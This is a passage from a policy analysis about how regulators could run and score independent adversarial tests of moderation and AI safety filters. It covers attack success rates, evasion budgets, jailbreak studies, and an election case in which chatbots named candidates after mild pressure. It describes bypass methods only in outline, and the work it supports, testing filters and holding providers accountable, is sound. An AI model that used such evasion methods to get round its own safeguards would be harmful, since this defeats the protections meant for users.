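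The exemption was temporary from the start, and a 2024 extension moved its expiry to 3 April 2026. Without another extension, messaging services have no EU-wide exemption after that date and no duty under this regulation to report their errors.

In May 2022 the Commission proposed a permanent law that would have let authorities order services to scan for child abuse material, using technology that was effective and kept errors as low as possible. An EU centre would have offered services suitable technology for free, after taking advice from technical experts. The centre could have tested products adversarially before recommending them. But in November 2025 the EU's national governments agreed on a version without compulsory scanning, which would make the exemption for voluntary scanning permanent. If scanning remains voluntary, a strict testing duty could discourage it, because a service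 could avoid the cost and embarrassment of a bad result by not scanning at all.

### The regimes compared

The table includes the DSA for comparison.

| Regime | Who must test | What is tested | Does evasion count? | Who checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: intimate image code | The service | Balance of precision and recall in hash matching | Not among the listed factors | Ofcom |
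| Britain: draft accuracy standards | The product's developer | Detection of terrorism and child abuse content | Yes, but a product might pass without simulated attacks | Ofcom or a body it appoints, from documents |
| Australia: standard covering generative AI | The provider of a high-risk service | Risk that people use the model to make illegal material | Implicitly, as misuse | eSafety, mainly from the provider's reports |
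| EU: temporary rules on child abuse material | The service, if it chooses to scan | False positives and overall error rate | No | Data protection authorities |
| EU: DSA | The auditor | Internal controls always, filters if there are doubts | Services must consider manipulation, but adversarial tests are usually optional | The European Commission |

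## How an independent adversarial test would be run and scored

None of these laws specifies how to run an adversarial test, so two competent testers could examine the same filter and report very different results, as two teams did with Perspective. Testers can avoid much of this disagreement by deciding a few things before they start and publishing those decisions with the result. For example, a regulator might ask outside testers to find out how easily fraudsters can get past a social network's filter that blocks posts offering fraudulent investments.

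### The policy and the threat model

The testers need a written rule for which posts count as violations, and they could base it on the law or on the network's own terms. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, point out that a company has already turned its terms into workable instructions. Legal definitions first have to become guidelines that a skilled person without legal training can follow, and some may be too vague for that, so the terms are easier to test against. But a company can rewrite them, and a filter that perfectly enforces a company's narrow definition of fraud may still miss much of what the law forbids. If the duty concerns illegal content, the testers should use the legal definition where they can.

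Somebody also has to decide the borderline cases. Gillespie and colleagues write that social networks first relied on their own employees' judgment and often underestimated the harm to women and to ethnic and sexual minorities. They warn that AI companies could repeat this mistake.

A careless choice of test items can make a filter look worse than it is. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 requests that other researchers had used as examples of what chatbots should refuse. Ten concerned political activities. Answering would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy for only one of them, and clearly would not have for two. The test still counted any answer to those two as a successful attack.

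The testers next define the threat model. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, recommends that developers state which evaders they have in mind. For the social network, the testers might choose a fraudster who writes the language well, has no inside knowledge, sees only whether a post appears and is willing to make ten attempts per post. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes that level of knowledge from two higher ones, in which the evader also sees the filter's scores or has full access to its inner workings.

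Nasr and colleagues assume an evader with a lot of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all. A regulator that wants to tell good filters from bad ones could run the test twice, once assuming an amateur and once assuming organised criminals, though that would cost more.

### Choosing the posts

To measure a filter's recall fairly, testers need a sample of posts drawn before moderation, which outsiders can rarely get without the company's help. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these samples from those drawn after moderation. If testers took 1,000 fraudulent posts from the network's record of removals, the filter would look excellent because it found many of them itself, while a sample of fraudulent posts still online would make it look terrible because it had already missed them.

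Other biases are harder to notice. Searching for typical fraud vocabulary misses fraudsters who avoid it. Old collections lack posts that users or platforms have since deleted. Sekwenz and colleagues cite research in which the share of tweets still available fell by about 2% a month for the first 18 months. Context also matters, because a reply that only expresses agreement can break the rules because of what it agrees with.

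Testing in more languages requires more posts and more staff. Sekwenz and colleagues want auditors to draw a separate sample for each EU country and analyse it in the local language. But dividing 1,000 posts among the EU's 24 official languages leaves about 42 each, and an attack success rate of 40% in one language would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Cutting that margin to five points would require about 370 posts per language, or nearly 9,000 in all, and testers and reviewers fluent in each language. A regulator with less money could test a few languages properly each year, including some in which the company employs few moderators.

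The testers also need lawful posts to check for over-blocking. A random sample of 5,000 would measure the share that the filter blocks to within about 0.4 percentage points, if the true share is near 2%. Random posts include few difficult cases, so the testers should add a set of lawful posts that resemble fraud, such as warnings about scams and genuine offers from licensed firms. They should score this set separately, because mixing the two would exaggerate how often the filter blocks ordinary posts. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of systems that detect attacks on chatbots, examines the related question of whether a threshold chosen on a curated collection of harmless requests still works on traffic like that of a real service.

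### Estimating recall when violations are rare

The test measures only how the filter handles the 1,000 posts. To estimate the filter's recall on the whole network, testers would also have to estimate how many violating posts nobody has found. If one post in 1,000 is fraudulent and the filter catches 95% of those, about one in 20,000 of the posts it lets through is a missed fraud. Reviewers would then have to read about 1.9 million of the posts it lets through, chosen at random, to estimate the number of misses to within 20% with 95% confidence.

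Stratified sampling reduces the work. Wei and colleagues describe the method in these steps:

1. A second classifier scores all the posts that the filter let through, and the testers sort them into bins by score.
2. Reviewers read a small pilot sample from each bin.
3. They then read more posts from the bins that contribute most to the uncertainty, because these are large or contain a mixture of violating and lawful posts.
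4. For each bin, the testers multiply the share of violating posts by the number of posts in the bin, and add up the results.

People label every sampled post, so a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

For example, suppose that a million unflagged posts contain 1,000 missed frauds, and that the second classifier places 800 of them among its 20,000 highest-scoring posts. Reviewers could then reach the same precision by reading roughly 31,000 posts instead of 96,000. Wei and colleagues measured smaller savings. In a simulation on 1.7 million news comments, the best version saved up to half the reading, and on six Reddit forums the savings ranged from 15% to 42%. The simulated filter looked for ten keywords and had a recall of 33%. Estimating its misses to within 20% would have placed its recall between 29% and 38%.

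The method is least reliable for posts disguised to evade the filter. A post that fools the filter may also fool the second classifier and end up in the huge low-scoring bin. In the example, reviewers would find only about five frauds in that bin, each representing some 40 others, so the estimate for the best-disguised posts would depend on those few cases.

Even so, platforms can already do much of this. According to Sekwenz and colleagues, Snapchat measures how common violations are from a daily random sample, with a five-point margin of error. YouTube estimates how many violations its systems miss, but its risk assessment does not give the sample size.

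### Letting the testers adapt

The testers submit the 1,000 fraudulent posts unaltered, and the filter catches 950. They leave the other 50 alone, since a fraudster has no reason to disguise a post that already gets through. They then rework each of the 950 up to ten times, using each failure to guide the next attempt.

A fixed list of altered posts can badly overstate robustness, though it would be cheaper and easier to repeat. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences for language models, whose originally reported attack success rates were mostly near zero. When they adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) draws the same lesson from earlier research, and with one stated exception, its experiments use only attackers who know the defence they face.

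The published result has to include the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The study counted its own attack as successful if any of 392 replies to a request was harmful, but the rival method got only one reply per request. In Chouldechova and colleagues' own experiment, an older chatbot gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of requests when each was sent 50 times unaltered. Repetition works on chatbots because their replies vary at random. A moderation classifier normally gives the same post the same score every time, so an evader has to change the post.

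On the social network, 380 of the 950 posts get through within ten attempts, an attack success rate of 40%. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the rate would be 40% within ten attempts and 92% within fifty. The network could then truthfully publish the 5% rate per attempt, while a critic could publish the 92% rate within fifty attempts. If some posts are harder to disguise than others, the rate would climb more slowly with further attempts.

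### Checking what got through

An altered post that gets past the filter counts as a bypass only if it still breaks the rule. A tester under pressure may change an offer so much that no reader would recognise it as one, in which case the filter is correct to let it through. If 420 altered posts got past the filter and reviewers decided that 40 of them were no longer fraudulent, counting those 40 would raise the attack success rate from 40% to 44%.

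The reviewers should not know which tester wrote a post. Sekwenz and colleagues propose that at least two people classify every item in an audit sample and that a team of experts resolve their disagreements. The testers should also publish how often the reviewers agreed, because frequent disagreement suggests the rule is unclear.

In tests of AI safety filters, reviewers have to judge the model's reply as well as the request, and there are usually too many replies for people to read. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, used software to score replies from leading chatbots and had people check 600 of them. Two people independently labelled a fifth of those 600, and their agreement was 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The software counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

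Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors. The measured success rate is the share of real successes that the judge recognises times the true success rate, plus the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes times the true failure rate. If software with these error rates had judged the social network's test, it would have reported 0.764 × 40% + 0.023 × 60%, or about 32%. That eight-point error is much larger than the sampling error, and testing more posts would not reduce it. Judging errors can also distort comparisons between companies. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge that is 80% accurate on each of two systems gives them success rates of 60% and 46%, although the true rate for both is 50%.

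### The result and the price of improving it

With 950 posts, the margin of error on the 40% attack success rate is about three points either way, assuming the posts are independent. If one tester found a trick and used it on 200 posts, those successes are closer to a single discovery, and the real uncertainty is larger.

The filter caught 950 of the 1,000 fraudulent posts before the attack and 570 after it, so its recall fell 38 percentage points, from 95% to 57%. MLCommons' *jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* calls a similar drop, measured with publicly known attacks on AI models, the "Resilience Gap".

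The network's 57% recall applies to fraudsters who work as hard as the testers did, not to all fraud. If such fraudsters wrote a fifth of the fraudulent posts and the others posted without disguise, overall recall would be about 87%, but the test doesn't measure the real share.

The provider tightens the threshold in response, and the testers start again. Recall under attack rises to 75%, but the share of lawful posts blocked also rises, from 2% to 8%. The table shows results for both settings on 10 million posts, of which one in 1,000 is fraudulent, assuming that every fraudster tries as hard as the testers to evade the filter.

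| | Original threshold | Tightened threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall under attack | 57% | 75% |
| Share of lawful posts blocked | 2% | 8% |
| Fraudulent posts caught (of 10,000) | 5,700 | 7,500 |
| Lawful posts blocked (of 9,990,000) | about 200,000 | about 799,000 |

The change stops 1,800 more fraudulent posts and blocks about 599,000 more lawful ones, or about 333 for each additional fraudulent post stopped. If fewer fraudsters evade the filter, the ratio is probably even worse.

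The provider has traded one kind of error for another without repairing the filter. To distinguish a repair from a trade, testers can limit the share of harmless items that a filter may block and then compare recall. *Beyond AUROC* does this with limits of 5% and 1%. On the social network, a repair would have to raise recall under attack while still blocking no more than 2% of lawful posts.

### What zero bypasses would mean

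Suppose the testers submitted 300 altered posts, chosen at random from a large collection, and none got through. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 1%, so the testers could say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 1%. Smaller samples can't rule out much higher failure rates. Sekwenz and colleagues report that EY typically checked 25 cases when more than 250 were available. At the same confidence level, finding no failures in 25 random cases is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 11%.

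The 1% limit applies only to posts drawn in the same way from the same collection. It does not cover posts from an evader who adapts, because those are not drawn at random.

Timm and colleagues show how much the choice of attacks matters. They built attacks on AI safety filters by combining known techniques, and counted an attack as a broad bypass if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in at least one subject area. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations (6%) were broad bypasses, compared with 385 of 500 combinations (77%) that an experienced tester had put together. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%. The tester had not adapted the attacks to a particular model.

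Neither method found a broad bypass in the OpenAI and Anthropic models. But The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that government testers at AISI, who could adapt their attacks, got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the tests may have used different model versions and definitions of success.

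### Measuring effort and time to repair

A success rate at a fixed budget does not measure how much effort the testers needed to succeed. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, imagine one chatbot that complies with a harmful request immediately and another that refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. With a budget of ten attempts, both have an attack success rate of 100%. They propose measuring how much computation an attacker needs to succeed half the time, much like the "work factor" that security engineers use to rate a system.

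One measure of robustness puts very different attacks on one scale, but it includes the cost of running the model under attack, which someone evading a social network's filter doesn't pay. A larger model therefore looks more robust partly because it is more expensive to run. The measured cost of one kind of attack rose twentyfold between a model with 0.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, but most of that rise came from the larger model costing about 14 times as much to run.

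Testers can instead record how long an expert takes to find the first bypass. AISI compared two AI systems released six months apart and eventually bypassed both, one in ten minutes and the other in more than seven hours. A single figure for a whole model would be misleading, because the time can also vary by type of request. The talk *State of Jailbreaks* describes a model that took about five hours to break on requests about biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful requests.

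How long a team takes to first bypass a filter depends heavily on luck. If the chance of success were the same in every hour, one team's time of seven hours would be consistent with a true average anywhere from two hours to more than 200. Several teams would have to attack the same filter independently to narrow that range.

A test can also be scored by how much it costs to find a bypass. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, puts the cost of finding a broad bypass with the group's own tools at $58 for the weakest model. For the two models that resisted, it gives only a lower limit of about $14,000. These amounts measure how hard a bypass is to find by random search, and an expert might spend far less.

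Effort to the first bypass suits filters where one success is enough to cause serious harm, such as those that stop a chatbot from helping with weapons. It is of little use for the social network, where one fraudulent post among millions matters less than the share that gets through, so a fixed-budget success rate is the better main score there.

Time to repair measures how long a weakness stays open after testers report it. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* says people will probably keep finding new ways around a filter after release, and recommends that developers monitor the risk continuously and respond quickly. A provider that quickly repairs a mediocre filter may protect users better than one that takes months to fix a strong filter. But a provider can appear to have fixed a weakness by blocking only the exact examples in the report. The testers should therefore count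 it as repaired only when fresh variations of the attack also fail, and check again that the filter hasn't started to block more lawful posts. The score means little for AI models that anyone can download because, as AISI notes, developers cannot patch copies they no longer host.

### Updates and tuning to the test

A test result describes the filter as it was on the day of the test. Timm and colleagues tested the latest models from four companies in the week of 29 June 2026. Two weeks later, three of the four had released newer models, which the team also tested. The update to Grok 4.3 removed all the broad bypasses for biological threats that expert-built attacks had found, but the newer model had at least as many as before in the other subject areas.

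*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends repeating tests in cycles, particularly after a major revision. A company that adjusts its filters every week could not practically run a full test with human testers after every change. It could instead rerun a small automated set of old attacks each time, and bring the testers back once a year and whenever it retrains a filter. The automated set would detect old weaknesses that had returned, but not new ones.

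If a test reuses old attacks, a provider can also train its filter on them and improve its score without making the filter much harder to evade. Timm and colleagues expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of widely shared attacks, so they mostly rewrote published techniques instead of copying them. FAR.AI also kept some of its attacks secret.

The social network's testers could check for tuning to known examples by giving the provider half of the 380 successful posts and keeping the rest hidden. If the repaired filter blocks 180 of the 190 shared posts but only 80 of the 190 hidden ones, the provider has mostly taught it to recognise the examples. The provider can record the hidden posts as soon as the testers submit them, so each new round needs new posts, which account for a large part of the cost of regular testing.

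A provider that knows when a test will take place could tighten its filter's threshold for that week and loosen it afterwards. Unannounced tests would make this harder. The testers could also compare the share of all posts blocked during the test with the share blocked in the weeks before and after, since a stricter filter will also block more lawful posts.

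## Who could run the tests and what access they need

A company that controls its tester can learn the date of an unannounced test and see the examples meant to stay hidden. The choice of tester therefore affects how much anyone can trust the score. Each of the five main candidates lacks something.

| Tester | Independence | Skill at evasion | Who pays | Access it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
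| Firm hired by the platform | Weak, since the platform can replace it | Varies; accounting firms do most audits | Platform | Broad, under the DSA's audit rules |
| Firm assigned by a regulator | Stronger, if it does not also want the platform's business | The regulator can choose for it | Platform or regulator | Whatever the regulator can order |
| Regulator's own laboratory | Strong towards platforms, weaker towards politicians | Depends on recruitment | Taxpayers, or platforms through fees | The regulator's full powers |
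| Vetted academics | Usually strong | Often high, but uneven | Research funders | Data, but not necessarily the filter |
| Campaign groups | Strong towards platforms, but with aims of their own | Usually basic | Donors | None |

Skill matters more here than in most audits because an unskilled tester makes a filter look stronger than it is. In Timm and colleagues' tests, attacks assembled by an expert succeeded far more often than random combinations. A platform that chooses its own tester has a reason to choose a lenient or inexperienced one. It may also do so without dishonesty, by taking the cheapest bid.

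Zornetta cites Claire Pershan of the Mozilla Foundation, who distinguishes "cooperative" audits, which the company commissions and pays for, as under the DSA, from "adversarial" ones, which outsiders carry out on their own initiative. The terms describe the auditor's relationship with the company, so a cooperative audit can still include an adversarial test. It can also produce findings unfavorable to the client, as FTI's audits of Pornhub did. But X's change of auditor shows that a platform can respond to criticism by hiring a different auditor.

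Zornetta also notes that people often cite financial auditing as a model. An auditor examines a bank's procedures for spotting suspicious activity instead of reviewing every transaction, and a platform's auditor could do the same for moderation. The comparison works for record-keeping but is less helpful for evasion, because a bank's auditor does not normally test the bank's controls by trying to launder money past them.

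If a regulator assigns the testing firm, the firm's next contract depends on what the regulator thinks of its work. In Britain, section 104 of the Online Safety Act already lets Ofcom appoint a "skilled person" to report on a service, and the service has to pay. Like the Commission's power to appoint outside experts, this power could cover an adversarial test. The firm would still have a conflict of interest if it also hoped to sell advice to the platform, so the regulator would need to forbid such work for a period before and after the test.

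Academics have already done much of the best work on moderation filters, and they publish their methods. But nobody can order a university to test the same filter every year, and a project may end when a doctoral student leaves. Campaign groups can act quickly and choose subjects that companies would prefer to avoid. But these groups have a reason to publicise a filter's failures and leave out its successes. They could counter this bias by publishing their test plan before they start. Academics and campaign groups are both better suited to checking an official test than to replacing it.

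### The DSA's independence rules

Article 37(3) of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, sets conditions for auditors. In the 12 months before the audit begins, a firm must not have supplied the platform with non-audit services related to the matters being audited, and it must promise not to supply any for 12 months after the audit ends. Its fee cannot depend on the result, and it must have proven expertise in risk management and the necessary technical competence.

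Recital 8 of the European Commission's audit regulation classes consultancy, software development and assessments made for a platform's internal purposes as non-audit services. These assessments include one-off jobs such as "third-party tests on the performance of content moderation systems". A firm that a platform hires to attack its filter therefore cannot audit that filter for the next year. Under the same recital, this rule should not exclude firms that have carried out the company's statutory financial audit.

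The rule makes sense because a firm that had declared a filter sound would be reluctant to find it defective a few months later. A firm that hoped to sell the platform more tests would also have a reason to be lenient.

But the rule causes problems when few firms know how to attack a filter. Suppose a specialist finishes an internal test of a platform at the end of March 2026. It cannot begin an audit of that platform until April 2027. If the audit ends in August 2027, the specialist cannot sell the platform another internal test until September 2028, 29 months after the first. A specialist that audits the platform every year can never sell it an internal test. The rule also covers companies connected to the platform, so work for one part of a large group can rule out an audit of another.

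Large accounting firms can accept this rule more easily because they have many other clients and services to sell. As a result, specialists tend to choose private testing, which pays them without the burdens of a full audit, and audits tend to go to firms whose main skill is checking records. A platform could also disqualify a specialist it feared by hiring that specialist for a small internal job, though there is no public evidence that any platform has done so.

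Accounting firms can subcontract the technical work, and under recital 3 several firms can share an audit. Article 4 of the regulation lets them pool their expertise, but each firm and subcontractor must meet the independence conditions individually. An accounting firm therefore cannot make up for missing skills by bringing in the specialist that tested the platform's filter last month. The platform itself checks whether its chosen auditors meet the conditions, even though it has the most to gain from a lenient check.

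Under the 12-month rule, an accounting firm could still bring in a specialist with no recent ties to the platform, because an adversarial test that forms part of the audit is an audit service. A specialist working for the Commission would not be supplying a service to the platform, so it could test the same filter every year without losing its right to audit, as long as it did no private work for the platform. Relaxing the rule would enlarge the pool faster, but it would weaken the present system's only protection against firms reviewing their own work.

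### What regulators can afford

A regulator with its own laboratory would not have to worry about specialists' other clients. The European Commission already has a research body, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, within its Joint Research Centre. The centre's work includes publishing guidance on data access, such as its *FAQs* (2025). In Britain, the AI Security Institute attacks AI safety filters itself, which shows that a government can recruit people with the necessary skills.

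In the example of the social network, testers reworked 950 fraudulent posts up to ten times each. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, they would make about 7,600 attempts. Assuming three minutes per attempt, that is roughly 380 hours, or ten weeks of work for one person. Testing one kind of content on one platform in all 24 official EU languages would take one person about five years, not including time to review the results.

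National regulators could not do this alone. MedDMO's *DSA implementation in practice* (2026) introduces its exploratory survey of 14 of these regulators, from June and July 2026, by noting that the Act's day-to-day operation depends on their resources. Germany has one of the clearest shortages. According to PPC Land, its regulator had about 37% of the staff in 2025 that German legislation had estimated it would need. The estimate was about 70 posts, so roughly 26 people were responsible for all its duties under the Act. The regulator is part of the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), which also oversees electricity, gas, telecommunications, post and railways.

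The problem already existed outside Germany in 2024. Democracy Reporting International's *From Policy to Practice* describes focus groups held that year with 12 people, eight of them from national regulators in six countries. Participants reported too few resources and difficulty recruiting. The group was small, and some of the regulators had only just started work. But recruitment is likely to remain difficult, because people who can break a filter can earn far more at a technology company.

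The Commission is mainly responsible for very large services and can charge them a yearly supervisory fee under Article 43. These fees could pay for a central laboratory shared by all the national regulators. This would be cheaper than building 27 national laboratories and would let testers reuse methods across platforms.

A central laboratory would still face pressure. In the opinion article *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer*, Zenner and Koomen (2026) object that the Commission polices technology companies while also courting the governments of their home countries. They count 171 EU digital laws enforced by 315 bodies, and say resources fall short almost everywhere. Wagner and colleagues, cited by Zornetta, are concerned that access to platforms' data gives a regulator considerable power. They favour separate "auditing intermediaries" that would verify the data and pass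 on only what the regulator needs. An intermediary could also run adversarial tests, but it would need its own staff and legal powers, and someone would have to supervise it.

The most practical arrangement is probably for the regulator to choose and pay outside specialists to run the tests, and to employ a small team that sets the threat model and repeats a sample of the specialists' attacks. The team wouldn't have to run every test itself, but it would need enough skill to recognise a weak one.

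### Levels of access

Even the best tester can draw only the conclusions that its access supports.

| Access | What the tester can do | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Submit items and see what happens to them | How the whole live service copes with an ordinary evader |
| Developer interface | Send many items quickly by computer | How the model or filter behaves on that route |
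| Test copy | Repeatedly submit material that nobody should publish | How the filter resists evasion, if the copy matches the live version |
| Scores and thresholds | See how close each item came to being blocked | Whether the classifier or its setting is at fault |
| Code and model weights | Design attacks from the filter's inner workings | How the filter copes with the best-informed evader |

If a tester gets past a filter using an ordinary account, that is strong evidence that the filter is weak, since anybody could do the same. If the tester fails, that is weaker evidence that the filter is strong, because somebody with more knowledge might still succeed. A filter that resists an expert who has read its code is very likely to resist an ordinary user, but an expert who gets past it may be relying on knowledge that no real evader has. A regulator should therefore compare results only when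 the testers had the same access.

A tester with an ordinary account can test a platform without warning it. But the tester sees only whether a post appears, and can't tell whether a classifier, a human moderator or the account's history determined the outcome. The platform may also suspend the account after a few attempts. A test should record suspensions because they are a real defence, but they make it hard to measure the filter separately. Posts that get through may reach real users unless the tester can keep them private.

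A test copy removes most of these difficulties. The tester can submit thousands of disguised posts without exposing anybody to them or losing the account. However, the company supplies the copy, which could have a newer model or a stricter threshold than the live service uses. The audit regulation treats such an error as a misstatement, but the auditor has to notice it first. One way to check is to send the same 1,000 harmless or borderline posts through the copy and the live service. If the decisions agree every time, the tester can be 95% confident that the two disagree on fewer than about 0.3% of posts of that kind. The comparison could still miss differences that affect only disguised material, so the sample should include some mildly altered posts.

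Testers who can see a filter's scores can tell why it failed, as Singh and colleagues did when they studied the pictures that Bluesky missed. The company can lower the threshold if an item scored just below it, though this increases over-blocking, but it needs a new rule if the existing ones don't cover the item's category. Scores also make evasion much easier, because testers can see whether each attempt gets them closer, so a high attack success rate with scores does not mean that ordinary users, who can't see the scores, would do as well.

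Testers rarely need the code and weights to judge a moderation filter. Hartmann and colleagues found serious errors in five commercial services using only inputs and outputs. Code is more useful when the law addresses rare but catastrophic failures, or when a company claims that its filter would withstand even an attack by an insider.

A sensible minimum for a yearly test of a large platform would be a test copy of the filter that shows its scores, plus a smaller unannounced test from ordinary accounts. If the two gave very different results, the tester could ask why. Estimating recall across the platform would still require a sample of posts taken before moderation.

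### The chatbot election test

A dispute during the 2026 US midterm elections shows why it matters how testers access a system. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR story, reported that chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates. Its figures came from a study of seven chatbots by Dewey Square Group, a political consultancy, for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong. For Anthropic's Claude, the share was about one in three.

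Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the researchers did part of the work through a developer interface, which software companies use to build Claude into their own products. This interface does not automatically include everything in the public chatbot. For example, Anthropic said it had recently changed the default instructions on its website to improve answers to requests for voting advice. A tester using the developer interface would not have seen the effect of that change.

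The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's answers through the interface and on the web and found them similar. That was the right check, but it was internal, so outsiders can't judge its size or method. If it had covered 200 questions by each route and found a third of the answers wrong by each, the true error rates could still differ by about nine percentage points, assuming the two sets of answers were independent. The two statements could also both be true, because some safeguards could have been missing without much effect on factual errors about registration deadlines.

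In January 2024, about 50 experts tested five AI models on election questions through developer interfaces and rated half the answers inaccurate. Their account in the Las Vegas Sun acknowledged that these interfaces don't always give the same answers as the public chatbots. A tester who uses a developer interface for speed should therefore repeat a random sample of the test on the public product and publish both results. If a company objects that safeguards "may not have been active" in the interface, it should have to identify which ones were missing so that others can check.

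The study measured factual accuracy rather than resistance to evasion. NPR's own smaller test was closer to an adversarial test. Its reporters posed as three invented voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first, but after two or three prompts with mild pressure, every chatbot except Google's Gemini had given the liberal and conservative voters lists of candidates. None gave the independent voter a list.

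OpenAI objected that the experiment deliberately sought a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Both points are fair about ordinary use, but they don't weaken the result as a test of the refusals, because such a test is meant to seek forbidden responses. Anthropic's answer was more useful. In a sample from one week in September, about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude included requests for advice on whom or what to vote for. That figure helps readers judge how much the weakness matters in practice, though it isn't evidence that the weakness doesn't exist.

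### Legal obstacles

An outsider who tests a filter from an ordinary account usually breaches the company's terms of service. Platforms commonly forbid fake accounts, automated data collection and posts that break their content rules, and AI companies often forbid attempts to get round their safeguards. A company can respond by closing the account. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising, saying that they had collected data without permission. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had criticised its moderation, partly for breach of contract. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, but the cost of defending even a weak claim can deter a small group.

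Computer misuse laws can make unauthorised access a crime. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, as passed, contains no general defence for research in the public interest. In the United States, a federal court held in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) that merely breaking a public website's terms was not a crime under the main computer fraud law. The case involved academics who planned to use false accounts to test for discrimination. Submitting a disguised post through the normal upload page is much like what they planned, but breaking into a platform's internal systems to read a filter's scores is not. Testers working across several countries have to comply with the strictest country's law.

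Data protection law matters most when a test uses real posts. These contain personal data, often about health, politics or religion, and a file of posts labelled as illegal may amount to a record of suspected offences, which EU law restricts further. The audit regulation gives DSA auditors access to personal data when they need it for an audit. Academics may be able to rely on special rules for research, but a campaign group may have more difficulty. Using invented posts avoids much of the problem but makes the test material less realistic.

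The ban on handling child abuse material is the hardest obstacle, because good intentions generally do not excuse making or possessing it. Tech Coalition, an industry body, says in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) that companies working within the ban may test lawful content and scenarios that resemble the illegal ones, but concedes that this limits what a test can reveal. Because a model may also produce illegal material when nobody is seeking it, testers need a procedure for reporting it before they begin. The coalition has written a standard form that companies can use to report such material to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and make clear that it came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim.

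In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would remove part of this obstacle by letting ministers authorise testers of AI models. Child protection bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation could qualify, and the plan also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Ministers must make detailed rules and name the testers before anyone can start under the amendment, which does not give every tester a legal defence. In July 2026 Tech Coalition was still urging policymakers in general to "create legal environments that enable clearly defined and robust safety testing".

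The British plan is aimed at what AI models generate, so it does not help anyone who needs realistic examples to test a moderation filter. The safest solution would be to give a copy of the filter to an organisation that already holds such material lawfully, whose staff could run the test and share only the scores.

### Researcher access under Article 40

The DSA gives some researchers a legal right to data, which a platform's terms of service cannot remove. Before the Act, this access depended on platforms' voluntary schemes, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator. Coimisiún na Meán handles many requests because many large platforms have their EU headquarters in Ireland.

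Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* describes two routes by which researchers can get data from platforms. Researchers who meet certain conditions can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts. To get other data, they must apply to a national regulator, which checks, among other things, that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets the procedure and technical conditions for the second route.

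Both routes serve research on systemic risks, and vetted researchers may also assess the measures platforms take to reduce those risks. A moderation filter is such a measure, so a researcher could reasonably request a sample of its past decisions, with scores. But Article 40 grants access to data and does not clearly grant a right to submit disguised posts or use a test copy. A platform can also ask the regulator to change a request if sharing the data would create a significant security weakness or expose trade secrets. A platform could easily make that argument about a filter's scores, and the regulator would have to decide how much risk to accept.

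*Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) finds that legal, technical and organisational barriers still hinder research under Article 40. The Commission has shown that it will enforce researchers' right to data by fining X in December 2025, partly for giving them insufficient access, as PPC Land reports. But the decision took years, longer than most research grants last.

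Article 40(3), quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, gives regulators a separate power that is more useful for testing. The Commission or the regulator in the platform's home country can require a very large service to explain "the design, the logic, the functioning and the testing" of its algorithmic systems. A regulator could already use this power to ask for the results of any earlier adversarial tests before deciding whether to send in its own tester.

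### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise, in a contract or a law, that testers who follow certain rules will not face legal action or lose their accounts. Software companies have long made such promises to people who look for security flaws and report them privately. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed extending the idea to AI models. Companies would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who followed a disclosure policy. They would also promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts, and could let an independent body, such as a university, decide who qualified.

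The second promise matters because an account suspension can end a project without any lawsuit. A company has more reason to resist this promise than the first, since a real evader could pretend to be a researcher. Registering testers in advance would deal with most impostors, but it would also let the company identify testers' accounts and treat them differently. An independent body could solve this by keeping the list of testers secret and confirming a tester's status only after the company had suspended the account.

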